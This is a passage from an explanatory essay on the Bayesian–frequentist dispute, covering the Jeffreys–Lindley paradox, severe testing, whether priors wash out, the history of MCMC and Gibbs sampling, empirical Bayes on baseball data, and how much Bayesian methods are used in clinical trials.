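| 10,000 | 5,098 | 50.98% | 11.7 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,980 | 50.098% | 117 | 99.2% |
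| 100,000,000 | 50,009,800 | 50.0098% | 1,169 | 99.9% |

Jeffreys described this effect in 1939, and Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) mentions an example with real data, a test of extrasensory perception in which the p-value was well below 0.01 but the Bayes factor was 12 in favour of no effect.

### Where the conflict comes from

One response is that no real coin is exactly fair, so nobody should give that hypothesis a probability of 1/2. But letting "fair" mean any chance of heads from 49.9% to 50.1% makes little difference: with 10,000 tosses, the Bayes factor is 12 instead of 11.7. A range this narrow matters only when there are enough tosses to distinguish the values inside it. Some exact hypotheses are also realistic. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) argues that they are often good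 approximations in particle physics, where a particle that doesn't exist can't produce any events.

The uniform alternative is easier to criticise. The best-fitting value of θ, 50.98%, makes the data 6.8 times as probable as a fair coin does. But the uniform prior puts 90% of its probability on values more than five percentage points away from 50%, which make the data practically impossible. Averaging over these values greatly lowers the probability of the data under the alternative. With an alternative that is uniform between 45% and 55%, the Bayes factor falls to 1.2 and the posterior for a fair coin to 54%. With one that is uniform between 48% and 52%, the posterior falls to 32%.

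This problem is worse for quantities with no upper limit, such as a distance. Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that the Bayes factor depends on the width of the alternative's prior. A wide enough prior can make almost any data favour the exact hypothesis, so a prior meant to express ignorance can determine the result.

A narrower prior reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. For any fixed prior that spreads smoothly over values near 50%, the Bayes factor in favor of the fair coin still grows with the sample size at a constant p-value. With even prior odds, the fair coin keeps a probability of 13% even if the Bayesian unfairly chooses 50.98% as the alternative after seeing the data, so a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence against a fair coin than many people assume.

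The disagreement also arises because the significance threshold stays at 0.05 whatever the sample size. If θ were 51%, a million tosses would typically give a result about 20 standard deviations from 500,000 heads. A result only 1.96 standard deviations away would be very surprising for such a coin, but a fair coin gives a result at least that far away in 5% of experiments. With the uniform alternative, the Bayes factor counts against a fair coin only if the p-value is below about 0.04 for 100 tosses, 0.003 for 10,000 and 0.0003 for a million. Frequentist theory doesn't require a threshold of 0.05 at every sample size, so frequentists can make it stricter as the sample grows, as Jeffreys thought they should.

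### Severe testing

Mayo responds by keeping error rates but using them to judge how large an effect the data support. A claim passes a *severe test* if the data agree with it and the test would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. For example, the severity of the claim that θ is above 50.5% is the probability of getting fewer heads than observed if θ were exactly 50.5%.

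| Claim about θ | Severity with 5,098 heads in 10,000 | Severity with 500,980 heads in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Above 50.1% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Above 50.5% | 0.83 | Below 0.001 |
| Above 51% | 0.48 | Below 0.001 |

Both results are good evidence of some bias towards heads, but the larger sample supports only a tiny one. Asking how large a bias the data support keeps people from treating a significant result in a huge sample as evidence of a large effect.

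Severity also gives frequentists a reason to distrust the 92%. If θ is really 50.5%, 10,000 tosses will produce a Bayes factor in favour of a fair coin about 97% of the time, so the calculation rarely detects this bias. Bayesians reply that such small biases are rare under the uniform alternative. If someone tossed many unfair coins with values of θ spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the Bayes factor would wrongly favour a fair coin for only about 3% of them. The two schools therefore disagree about whether a method has to work well for each possible bias, or only on average over the biases that the prior makes plausible.

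In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), Mayo objects more broadly that likelihoods measure how well two hypotheses fit the data relative to each other, but not how reliable that comparison is. For instance, after any sequence of coin tosses, anyone could invent the hypothesis that the coin had to produce exactly that sequence, and it would fit perfectly. A Bayesian would give this hypothesis a tiny prior, while Mayo wants to reject it because inventing a hypothesis this way always produces a perfect fit, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

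But severity doesn't measure how probable a claim is. Suppose a bag holds 999 fair coins and one that lands heads 51% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it 10,000 times and gets 5,098 heads. The claim that this coin favours heads has a severity of 0.975, but the probability that it is the biased one is only 0.7%. Even Fisher and Neyman would have accepted the prior of 1 in 1,000 used to calculate that probability.

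### Where the numbers coincide

The conflict over large samples disappears if the question is whether the true effect is above or below a given value. Suppose that 25 patients take a drug and their blood pressure falls by an average of 4 points, with a known standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√25, or 2, so the average is two standard errors above zero. If the drug has no effect, the probability of an average fall of at least 4 is 2.3%, which is the one-sided p-value. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true average fall is a normal distribution centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so the probability that the true fall is zero or less is also 2.3%.

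The two numbers are equal because the normal curve is symmetric. The chance that the observed average is at least 4 points above a true value of zero equals the chance that the true value is at least 4 points below an observed average of 4. The two numbers would generally differ with an informative prior or a different stopping rule.

For nine heads and three tails, each p-value equals the posterior probability that the coin doesn't favour heads, under a different prior. This probability is 0.073 with a prior proportional to 1/θ, and 0.033 with one proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The uniform prior gives 0.046.

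With 5,098 heads in 10,000 tosses, the one-sided p-value is 0.025. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the chance of heads also gets 0.025 for the probability that this chance is 50% or less. The 92% probability of a fair coin came from asking whether the chance was exactly 50% and giving that value half of the prior probability.

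## Does shared evidence make people with different priors agree?

Fisher objected that two equally ignorant people could get different answers from the same data. Bayesians usually reply that such differences are temporary, because shared evidence gradually overwhelms the priors, or *washes them out*. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) traces a strong version of this reply to Savage. He held that Bayesians will eventually learn the truth if the evidence is informative and they didn't start by giving the truth a probability of zero, which would mean that any two of them end up agreeing.

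### A sceptic and an optimist

Suppose two people want to know how often a treatment works. The sceptic has a Beta(1, 9) prior and expects it to work 10% of the time, while the optimist has a Beta(9, 1) prior and expects 90%. After k successes in n trials, their posterior means are (1 + k)/(n + 10) and (9 + k)/(n + 10).

| Successes | Sceptic's mean | Optimist's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials yet | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
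| 3 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 300 in 1,000 | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

The gap is always 8/(n + 10), so it shrinks towards zero whatever the results are.

They can still disagree about finer questions. After 1,000 trials, the sceptic gives a 56% probability that the success rate is below 30%, while the optimist gives 34%. The gap between their means shrinks roughly as 1/n, but each person's uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√n, so the gap stays noticeable relative to the uncertainty for a long time. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulated a similar pair watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities still differed by 23 percentage points on at least one question about the coin.

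Agreement also takes more evidence if people hold their priors more firmly. With Beta(100, 900) and Beta(900, 100), which have the same means as before, the two people's estimates are still 20% and 60% after 300 successes in 1,000 trials. When events are rare, the relative gap between estimates also closes slowly. If the treatment works only once in 1,000 trials, the original sceptic's estimate is 0.2% and the optimist's is 1%, five times as high.

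### Exchangeability

Both people assumed that the treatment has a fixed but unknown success rate. De Finetti didn't believe in unknown probabilities, but he proved in 1931 that people can reason as if such probabilities existed if they consider the observations *exchangeable*. This means they give the same probability to any two sequences of the same length with the same number of successes. For three patients, "success, success, failure" must be as probable as "failure, success, success".

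De Finetti's theorem is about an endless series of yes-or-no observations. If someone considers every finite stretch of it exchangeable, then their probability for any particular sequence with k successes in n trials equals

the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over some prior for θ

Their beliefs therefore match those of someone who thinks the series has an unknown success rate θ and puts a prior on it. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) compares this to picking a coin's weighting at random and then tossing that coin repeatedly. With a uniform prior, for example, their predictions follow Laplace's rule of succession and move towards the observed frequency.

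*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) points out that the theorem can fail for a finite series. If someone draws both balls from a bag holding one red and one black, the two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no prior for θ can give both "red, red" and "black, black" a probability of zero. People also have to decide whether order matters. If a surgeon improves with practice, successes are more likely among later patients, so the results aren't exchangeable.

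### Why the intervals agree too

After 300 successes in 1,000 trials, the sceptic's 95% credible interval runs from 27.0% to 32.7% and the optimist's from 27.8% to 33.5%. A frequentist's exact confidence interval runs from 27.2% to 32.9%. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* explains why all three are so close.

In large samples, the posterior is approximately a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with standard deviation

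1/√(n × I(θ))

where I(θ) is the Fisher information from one observation. For a proportion p this is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.4 percentage points here. The prior doesn't appear in the formula. With a lot of data, the likelihood is negligible outside a narrow range around the estimate, and a smooth prior is almost flat within that range. It therefore multiplies the top and bottom of Bayes' theorem by nearly the same amount and cancels out. According to Fischer (2025), in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, Antoine Augustin Cournot made an informal argument of this kind in 1843. Sergei Bernstein gave a rigorous proof for proportions in lecture notes from Kharkiv in 1917. Neyman had attended his lectures as an undergraduate.

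A frequentist uses the same curve, with the same standard deviation, to describe how the maximum likelihood estimate varies around the true value over repeated samples. The interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the estimate therefore contains 95% of the posterior probability, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. As Freedman put it in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (1999), Bayesians and frequentists are free to use each other's intervals.

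The theorem requires a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of unknowns, all of which the data can determine. The prior must also be continuous and positive at the true value. The prior that gave a probability of 1/2 to the coin being fair isn't continuous, because it has a spike there, so the theorem doesn't rule out the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The theorem also doesn't specify how large a sample has to be, but simulations in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggest several hundred to several thousand observations.

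### Merging of opinions

In 1962 the American statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about agreement that doesn't require exchangeability or any particular model. Suppose two people see the same observations, and neither gives a probability of zero to any event that the other thinks might happen. Then both should be certain that their predictions will *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event in the series will shrink to zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition on zero probabilities is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

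The proof depends on comparing how well the two people have predicted the data. After 30 successes in 100 trials, the sceptic had given the observed sequence about 480 times the probability the optimist had. After 300 in 1,000, the ratio is about 820, and it will level off near 880 if the share of successes stays at 30%. The sceptic gained almost all of this advantage in the early trials. Once the ratio stops changing, the two people predict new results equally well, because their predictions are practically the same.

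The two people's certainty doesn't cover any exact success rate, such as 30%, because both gave each exact rate zero probability. QuantEcon notes that their agreement in that case follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem instead.

### Possibilities that a prior excludes

If one person is sure that the success rate is 30% and another is sure that it is 75%, no data will change either person's mind. A prior can also exclude a whole range of rates. Someone who spreads all their belief evenly between 0 and 20% will have a posterior mean of 19.8% after 300 successes in 1,000 trials. If 30% of trials keep succeeding, they will become ever more confident that the rate is just under 20%.

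Such exclusions are easy to miss because they are often part of the model. The sceptic and the optimist both gave zero probability to a success rate that changes over time. If the disease slowly becomes resistant to the treatment, they will still come to agree, but their shared forecast will be wrong. People with more complicated models may exclude different possibilities. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that typical pairs of beliefs do not merge, and that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs.

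### Too many unknowns

For a coin or an ordinary die, a Bayesian whose prior doesn't exclude the truth will converge on it. This isn't guaranteed for a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a prior that Freedman built for this case in 1963. The true distribution was geometric, meaning each number's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous number's, and its parameter was 1/4. The prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior converged on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

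The trouble comes from the rare high numbers. Two distributions can give nearly the same probabilities to the common faces and still differ by a huge factor on the rare ones. If the candidate distributions close to the true one make a rare number almost impossible, each occurrence of that number is strong evidence against them.

Bayesians objected that nobody would use such a prior, and Diaconis and Freedman conceded that Freedman had designed it to fail. So they looked at priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. One problem was to find the centre of a set of measurements without knowing the shape of the errors. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate kept swinging between two wrong values as data accumulated, although a simple average would have converged on the right one.

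*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives an easier case, based on a mistake Linero saw while reviewing a paper. An analyst wants to learn the whole distribution of some quantity, such as people's exact heights, and starts with a guess that counts as α observations. After N real observations, the guess has a weight of α/(α + N) and the data have the rest. If α is fixed, the guess's weight shrinks toward zero as N grows. But an analyst who isn't sure how far to trust the guess might give α a prior too. The model, a Dirichlet process, implies that exact values will recur, especially if α is small. Precise measurements almost never recur, so the analyst's estimate of α keeps growing as more data arrive.

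The choice of prior for α matters more than most analysts would expect. Under Linero's formula, an exponential prior with a mean of just one observation leaves the guess with 32% of the weight however much data the analyst collects. A half-Cauchy prior, which makes very large values of α more likely, moves the weight of the guess toward 100%. A half-normal prior, which makes such values much less likely, lets the weight fall to zero, as it should.

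Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior converges on the truth if the prior gives positive probability to distributions that predict almost as well as the true one, as measured by their expected logarithmic score. Linero's model does not meet this condition. Even when the condition is met, convergence can be slow. Freedman warns that data overwhelm the prior only when the sample is large compared with the number of unknowns, which it was not in the earlier example of 100 quantities measured once each. With infinitely many unknowns, credible intervals may not have the coverage of confidence intervals even when the estimates converge.

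### When the evidence can't separate two hypotheses

Suppose engineers have tested 1,000 rubber seals for ten years each, and none has leaked. On one theory, the rubber crumbles in its twentieth year. On the other, it lasts for a century. Both theories predict no leaks in the first ten years, so the Bayes factor (usually called the *likelihood ratio* when both hypotheses are exact) is 1. For someone who gave the crumbling theory a 1% probability,

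posterior odds = 1 × 1/99 = 1/99

They are still at 1%, and someone who started at 50% is still at 50%. Another million seals tested for ten years wouldn't change either number. (Some people argue that AI catastrophe is a case of this kind, a claim that a later section examines.)

By contrast, even a large disagreement shrinks quickly when the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses. If each observation were twice as probable under the crumbling theory, ten observations would multiply its odds by 1,024, putting the two people at 91% and 99.9%.

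The merging theorem still holds for the seals. Both people make the same predictions about tests that stop at ten years, and results from tests that ran past twenty years would soon settle their disagreement. But the theorem only covers events that people will eventually observe, and these two may have to decide whether to use the seals before tests run that long.

Data can also determine a combination of two quantities without determining either one. Suppose 12% of people in an anonymous survey admit to evading tax. If 60% of evaders admit it, then 20% of people evade tax. If only 30% admit it, then 40% do. A larger survey would measure the 12% more precisely but wouldn't show whether 20% or 40% is right. Statisticians say that the data do not *identify* the rate of evasion. Two people could expect exactly the same results from the next survey and still never agree on how much evasion there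 is.

### Disagreement about what the evidence means

Shared evidence can even make people disagree more. Suppose two people both give a claim a 50% probability, and then a newspaper publishes five reports supporting it. One person thinks such a report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The other thinks the newspaper is biased and that such a report is only two-thirds as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If both treat the reports as independent and apply Bayes' theorem correctly, the first person ends up at 99.9% and the second at 12%.

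They could eventually find out how reliable the newspaper is if they can check its reports against the facts. Otherwise, Acemoglu and colleagues show, a little uncertainty about what the evidence means can leave a lasting disagreement. In a version of their example, a source sends a long series of signals about whether the world is in state A or state B. Ann is almost sure that about 70% of the signals will point to the true state, give or take half a percentage point. Bob is almost sure that the figure is about 72%, with the same margin. Each also allows a small chance that the signals mean nothing, in which case any percentage is possible.

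If 70% of the signals point to A, Ann becomes almost certain of A, even if she started with a probability of 1/3. But 70% is outside the range Bob expected, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and keeps his prior of, say, 2/3. Before seeing any signals, each was almost sure that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

Bob's reaction is less odd than it sounds. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that traces of nuclear material at three sites would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but if inspectors found traces everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. However, the sharp cut-offs in Bob's example affect the result. Disagreement can persist if people think large departures from the expected percentage are fairly plausible, but not if they think the probability of such departures falls off as fast as in a normal distribution.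 Even where disagreement can persist, people's beliefs may stay close together for a long time before they separate.

### How much confidence the theorems justify

In the late 1940s the American mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under very general conditions, Bayesians will converge on the truth, except for a set of possible true values to which their own prior gives a total probability of zero. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, accepted this as completely satisfactory if nature picks the true value at random with known odds. But if the true value is fixed and unknown, and someone chose the prior for convenience, the true value could be one of the exceptions.

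The philosopher Gordon Belot turned this into an objection to Bayesianism. *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) ("orgulity" means pride) argues that the convergence theorems are a liability because they require rational people to be arrogant about their own future success. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) is more constructive, treating convergence on the truth as a basic requirement that should guide the choice of prior. That would rule out priors like the one Linero criticised, but it wouldn't help with the seals, because the ten-year tests leave every prior unchanged.

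Diaconis and Freedman recommend a check, credited to I. J. Good, in which people invent possible data, calculate their posteriors, and see whether they could accept the results. Two people who disagree can do this together. The sceptic and the optimist would find that 790 trials would bring their estimates within one percentage point of each other, whatever the outcomes. The theorems guarantee this kind of agreement only to people who share a suitable model, and only about things the data can reveal. The engineers would find that no result of a ten-year test could bring them any closer, so they would have to run a longer test or defend their priors on other grounds.

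## How did the dispute turn into coexistence?

In the mid-1980s most scientists still analysed their data without Bayesian methods. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician who mostly worked in the frequentist tradition, gave four reasons in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (Efron, 1986). Scientists could apply Fisher's methods almost automatically. Frequentists paid more attention to building a model, and they could solve part of a complicated problem separately. Their methods also had a reputation for objectivity. Efron thought Bayesians could overcome all this but had a lot of work to do. Much of what changed over the following decades was computing, and by the time he wrote *A 250-Year Argument* (Efron, 2013), he thought the two schools might be heading for a "coalition government".

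### Why Bayesian analysis was impractical

Bayes' theorem divides by P(D), the probability of the data averaged over every possible value of the unknowns. In the drug trial, with one unknown recovery rate and a Beta prior, this average has a simple formula and the posterior is another Beta distribution. Most problems have no such formula, but a statistician can approximate the average by trying, say, 100 values of each unknown. Two unknowns require 10,000 combinations, and ten require 10²⁰, which would take a computer about 3,000 years at a billion combinations per second.

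Random draws from the posterior offer a way around this, because someone who had 10,000 of them could answer almost any question by counting. If 9,600 of the draws were above 50%, for example, the probability that the recovery rate is above 50% would be about 96%. The difficulty is making the draws without knowing P(D).

### From physics to statistics

*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) describes how physicists at Los Alamos had already solved a problem of this form. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues wanted the average properties of a large group of particles. The probability of any arrangement of the particles is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is its energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant, but nobody could add up this quantity over all the arrangements. So they started with one arrangement and moved a particle slightly at random.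 If the energy fell, they accepted the move. If it rose by ΔE, they accepted the move with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise they kept the old arrangement and counted it again. The rule uses only the ratio of the two arrangements' probabilities, so the unknown total cancels out. Their runs used 16 steps to settle down and another 48 to 64 to collect results, which took four to five hours on the Los Alamos computer.

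The same procedure samples from a posterior if each arrangement is a set of values for the unknowns, with probability proportional to prior times likelihood. Statisticians call such methods *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each step depends only on the one before, and Monte Carlo means calculation by random sampling.

W. K. Hastings published a general version for statisticians in 1970. One of his examples updated the unknowns one at a time, but readers overlooked it. Stuart and Donald Geman used that approach for image processing in 1984 and named it *Gibbs sampling*, after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Mainstream statisticians only took notice in 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed how widely it applied. Robert and Casella heard Smith present the idea at a workshop in Quebec in 1989, and they remember the shock. By 1991, a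 program called BUGS (Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling) let people without much expertise fit complex models this way.

Weak computers explain part of the long delay. In *From EM to Data Augmentation*, Tanner and Wong (2011) think a deeper reason was that the problems in statistics textbooks had a different structure from those in physics. In the 1980s statisticians learned to treat missing or hidden quantities as extra unknowns, which made the physicists' methods fit. Even Julian Besag, who had come close to the Gibbs sampler in the 1970s, doubted that his technique would be much use beyond yes-or-no variables.

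### The Gibbs sampler step by step

For example, a posterior might give two unknowns, x and y, normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8. If y is known, x has a normal distribution with mean 0.8y and standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The same holds for y if x is known. The sampler uses only these two conditional distributions.

1. Start anywhere, for example at y = 5, which is far too high.
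2. Draw x from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 × 5 = 4 and standard deviation 0.6. Say the result is 3.7.
3. Draw a new y, this time with mean 0.8 × 3.7 = 2.96. Say the result is 3.2.
4. Draw a new x with mean 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56, and carry on in the same way.

Each full cycle multiplies the starting point's influence by 0.64, so after ten cycles the initial 5 contributes only about 0.06. The statistician discards the early draws. In the long run, both numbers are above zero in about 40% of the remaining pairs, which is the correct probability.

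The method works because if a pair already comes from the right joint distribution, replacing x with a fresh draw, given y, doesn't change that distribution. But successive pairs resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent draws would. Here 1,000 cycles estimate the mean of x about as precisely as 220 independent draws. If the correlation were 0.99, they would be only about as precise as ten.

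Gelfand and Smith applied the sampler to models with many linked unknowns. For example, a researcher might have recovery times for 20 patients in each of 50 hospitals. Each hospital has its own true average, these averages vary around a national one, and patients vary around their hospital's average. The 50 hospital averages, the national average and two variances make 53 unknowns. Robert and Casella call such problems a nightmare for Bayesians before 1990, because nobody could do the integrals.

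But each unknown is easy to handle if the others are known. A hospital's average then has a normal distribution, centred between the mean for its own patients and the national average. The national average depends only on the 50 hospital averages and how much they vary. Each variance depends on a spread that the researcher can calculate directly. The sampler draws each unknown in turn, then repeats. Adding a layer for regions would add more easy steps, whereas a grid with 100 values for each of the 53 unknowns would need 10¹⁰⁶ combinations.

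### Checking that the sampler has run long enough

A common check is to start several chains in different places and compute R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. Geweke's check compares an early part of one chain with a late part. Neither check can prove that the sampler has converged, because every chain may have missed the same region.

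A chain can also converge and still give an imprecise answer. In *bayesics*, a paper describing a software package, Sewell and Arakkal (2026) ran a standard Bayesian program 500 times on a simple problem with its default settings. The program reported a simulation error of 0.003 to 0.005 for its main estimate. But the lower end of the 95% credible interval varied by about 0.013 from run to run, and researchers often use that end to decide whether an effect is real.

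### Getting the prior from the data

Computers didn't resolve Fisher's question of where the prior should come from, but in problems with many similar unknowns, the data can supply it. This approach is called *empirical Bayes*, and *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) demonstrated it on baseball data.

Efron and Morris took the batting averages (the share of attempts that end in a hit) of 18 players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Luck alone would give such averages a standard deviation of about 0.066, and the actual figure was 0.070, so the players probably differed much less in ability than in results. Efron and Morris estimated from this spread that they should move each player's early average about 79% of the way towards the group's average (on a transformed scale),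 rather than use it unchanged as the prediction.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Empirical Bayes prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

The new predictions were closer for 15 of the 18 players. On the transformed scale, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5. In ordinary batting averages, the typical error fell from about 0.065 to 0.035.

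A Bayesian can treat the spread of abilities as a prior, but a frequentist doesn't have to. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more quantities measured with equal normal errors, moving the measurements towards any fixed guess by a suitable amount reduces the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

This guarantee covers the total error, not each player's. Efron and Morris had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, who was known to be exceptional, as a hard case, and the method moved his prediction too far. In the worst case, a single player's expected squared error could be 4.6 times as large as with the raw average. When Efron and Morris limited how far any prediction could move, Clemente's rose to 0.334 and the overall improvement went from a factor of 3.5 to 3.9. The formula doesn't determine whether Clemente belongs with the other 17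 players, which is the reference class problem again.

Critics raised a similar objection to adjusting the US census in the 1980s, because the proposed model used data from one state to correct the count in another. Fienberg reports that frequentists now commonly "borrow strength" across areas in this way. Modern data sets also make the idea hard to avoid. Efron describes a study that compared 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. The gene with the largest difference scored 5.29, but the highest of thousands of scores is probably partly due to chance, and empirical Bayes reduced the gene's estimated effect to 4.07.

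### Judging Bayesian methods by their error rates

Other compromises applied Neyman's standard to Bayesian results. For example, a measurement x might have an error with standard deviation 1, and the true value might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 95% credible interval is then x/2 ± 1.39. Intervals made this way contain the true value 99.4% of the time if it is 0, but only 41% of the time if it is 3. The average is 95% if the true values follow the prior.

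Fraser (2011), in *Rejoinder*, called this a poor trade-off because confidence intervals keep their coverage whatever the true values are. A Bayesian can answer that true values as large as 3 are very rare under this prior and the credible interval is 29% shorter than the confidence interval. As with optional stopping, the strength of that answer depends on how good the prior is.

*Calibrated Bayes* is an attempt to accommodate both points. In 1980 George Box proposed that scientists use Bayes' theorem to estimate quantities within a model and frequentist tests to criticise the model itself. In 1984 Donald Rubin argued that Bayesians should want their 95% intervals to contain the truth about 95% of the time in the problems they actually meet. Roderick Little later developed these ideas into a general programme. In *On the future of astrostatistics* (2012), the astronomer Thomas Loredo writes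 that Little criticised his fellow Bayesians for not testing their models enough.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi made such testing central to their account of Bayesian statistics in 2013. They thought that scientists usually know their model is wrong in some way, so a posterior calculated within it isn't enough. They recommended simulating new data from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look similar. If the first 14 patients in the 20-patient trial recovered and the last six didn't, the posterior would be the same as for any other order, because the model assumes a constant recovery rate. But that assumption also makes all 38,760 possible orders equally likely, and only 2 of them separate the recoveries from the failures completely, so something probably changed during the trial. This check violates the likelihood principle, as p-values do.

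Some Bayesians choose a prior for its error rates. Efron used Jeffreys's prior to estimate the correlation between 22 students' marks in two tests, which was 0.498 in the sample. The 90% credible interval was 0.164 to 0.718, almost the same as Neyman's 90% confidence interval of 0.164 to 0.717. Efron also estimated that 79% of the variation in the marks lies along a single line. For this share, Jeffreys's prior gave an interval of 68% to 89%, while a frequentist method based on 10,000 simulated data sets gave 63% to 88%. Statisticians have since found priors with better coverage for such problems. But a prior chosen for its coverage no longer expresses a belief, so using one is a large concession for subjective Bayesians.

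James Berger, an American Bayesian, proposed a compromise on testing. Suppose the true value is either −1 or 1, and a measurement has an error with standard deviation 1. A frequentist can choose 1 whenever the measurement is above zero and −1 otherwise, and will be wrong 16% of the time. That error rate is the same for a measurement of 0.1, which is very weak evidence for 1, as for a measurement of 3, which is strong evidence. Berger would instead report how often the test errs among results of the same strength. If the true value is −1, only 0.25% of measurements that are either 3 or −3 will be 3, and so lead to the wrong choice. For measurements of 0.1 or −0.1, the error rate is 45%.

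These percentages are real frequencies. They are also the posterior probabilities that the true value is −1 for someone who started with even odds. Loredo found that the method appealed to the astronomers he worked with because it does what they had thought p-values did. It still requires a prior, though, and even odds would be badly wrong for the bag of 999 fair coins and one biased coin.

### Pragmatism and actual use

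Many statisticians stopped feeling they had to choose a side. *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2026) quotes Art Dempster's remark that an analysis can be Bayesian or frequentist but a person cannot. In 2011 Robert Kass called this attitude "statistical pragmatism". He argued that confidence intervals and credible intervals are both statements about an idealised model, and that in either case the scientist has to judge how well the model fits the world. Gelman (2010), in *Bayesian Statistics Then and Now*, thought the key to a good method was the information it lets people use, not its philosophy.

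The change took decades. Moore (1997), in *Bayes for Beginners?*, cited surveys suggesting that people still made little use of Bayesian techniques. Efron (2005), in *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*, expected huge data sets to force a combination of the two approaches. By 2013, perhaps a quarter of the papers in the applied journal Efron edited used Bayes' theorem, mostly without genuine prior information. A post on Gelman's blog, *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), describes Bayesian statistics as rising gradually, then rapidly, then more slowly over the past fifty years.

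Frequentist methods still dominate medicine. Sewell and Arakkal counted biomedical papers that contain the phrase "credible interval" and found a steep increase from about 2003, but "confidence interval" remains far more common. *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials* identified Bayesian methods in only 640 of 84,850 cancer trials conducted between 2004 and October 2024, or 0.75%. Turner, Tweed and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials*, looked for large, late-stage trials whose main analysis was Bayesian. They found 69 published from 2019 to 2024, with the yearly number rising from 7 to 15. (The next section covers what regulators accept.)

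In 49% of the trials where these researchers explained their choice, they wanted to state directly how probable it was that a treatment worked. In only 16%, they wanted to use outside information through the prior. Of the trials with clearly described priors, 75% used only vague or weak ones. Most of these researchers wanted a posterior but had little interest in the prior, which is roughly the practice Fisher attacked in 1922.

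Researchers also mix the two approaches within a single study. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) reviewed 36 studies of experiments that assign treatments according to earlier results. Eight used Bayesian rules to assign people to treatments and then judged the decisions by frequentist error rates. Martin found the same concern with error rates in *Bayesian Analysis* and thinks it comes from a change in statisticians' work. They used to advise scientists on particular problems, but now they mostly publish methods for strangers to find online, and these users want to know that a method usually gives the right answer.

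### What remained in dispute

Not everyone welcomed this coexistence. In 2005 Little called switching between the two philosophies "inferential schizophrenia". The philosophies can disagree even on simple problems, and he thought statisticians lost credibility when they could not say which was right. Loredo agreed. He suspected that the best statisticians get good results from either approach because they have good judgement, but that doesn't help people who need explicit principles.

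Fraser, by contrast, criticized the Bayesian side. He called a Bayesian posterior "quick and dirty confidence", an approximation that people mistake for a probability because they have made up the missing prior. In *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (Matloff, 2025), Norm Matloff accepted priors based on real data and did not mind people using hunches in the stock market, but he wanted hunches kept out of medical research. He argued that priors are unnecessary if different ones give the same answer, and that nobody can say which answer is correct if they don't. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, who had trained as a frequentist and become a Bayesian, replied that the objectivity of frequentist methods had always been an illusion.

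The argument over stopping rules has also continued. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) simulated trials in which researchers check the data repeatedly. Without a correction, extra checks produced more false positives in Bayesian trials too. An announcement that a treatment worked became less informative, even for people who agreed on the prior, so someone who hears only that conclusion needs to know how often the researchers checked.

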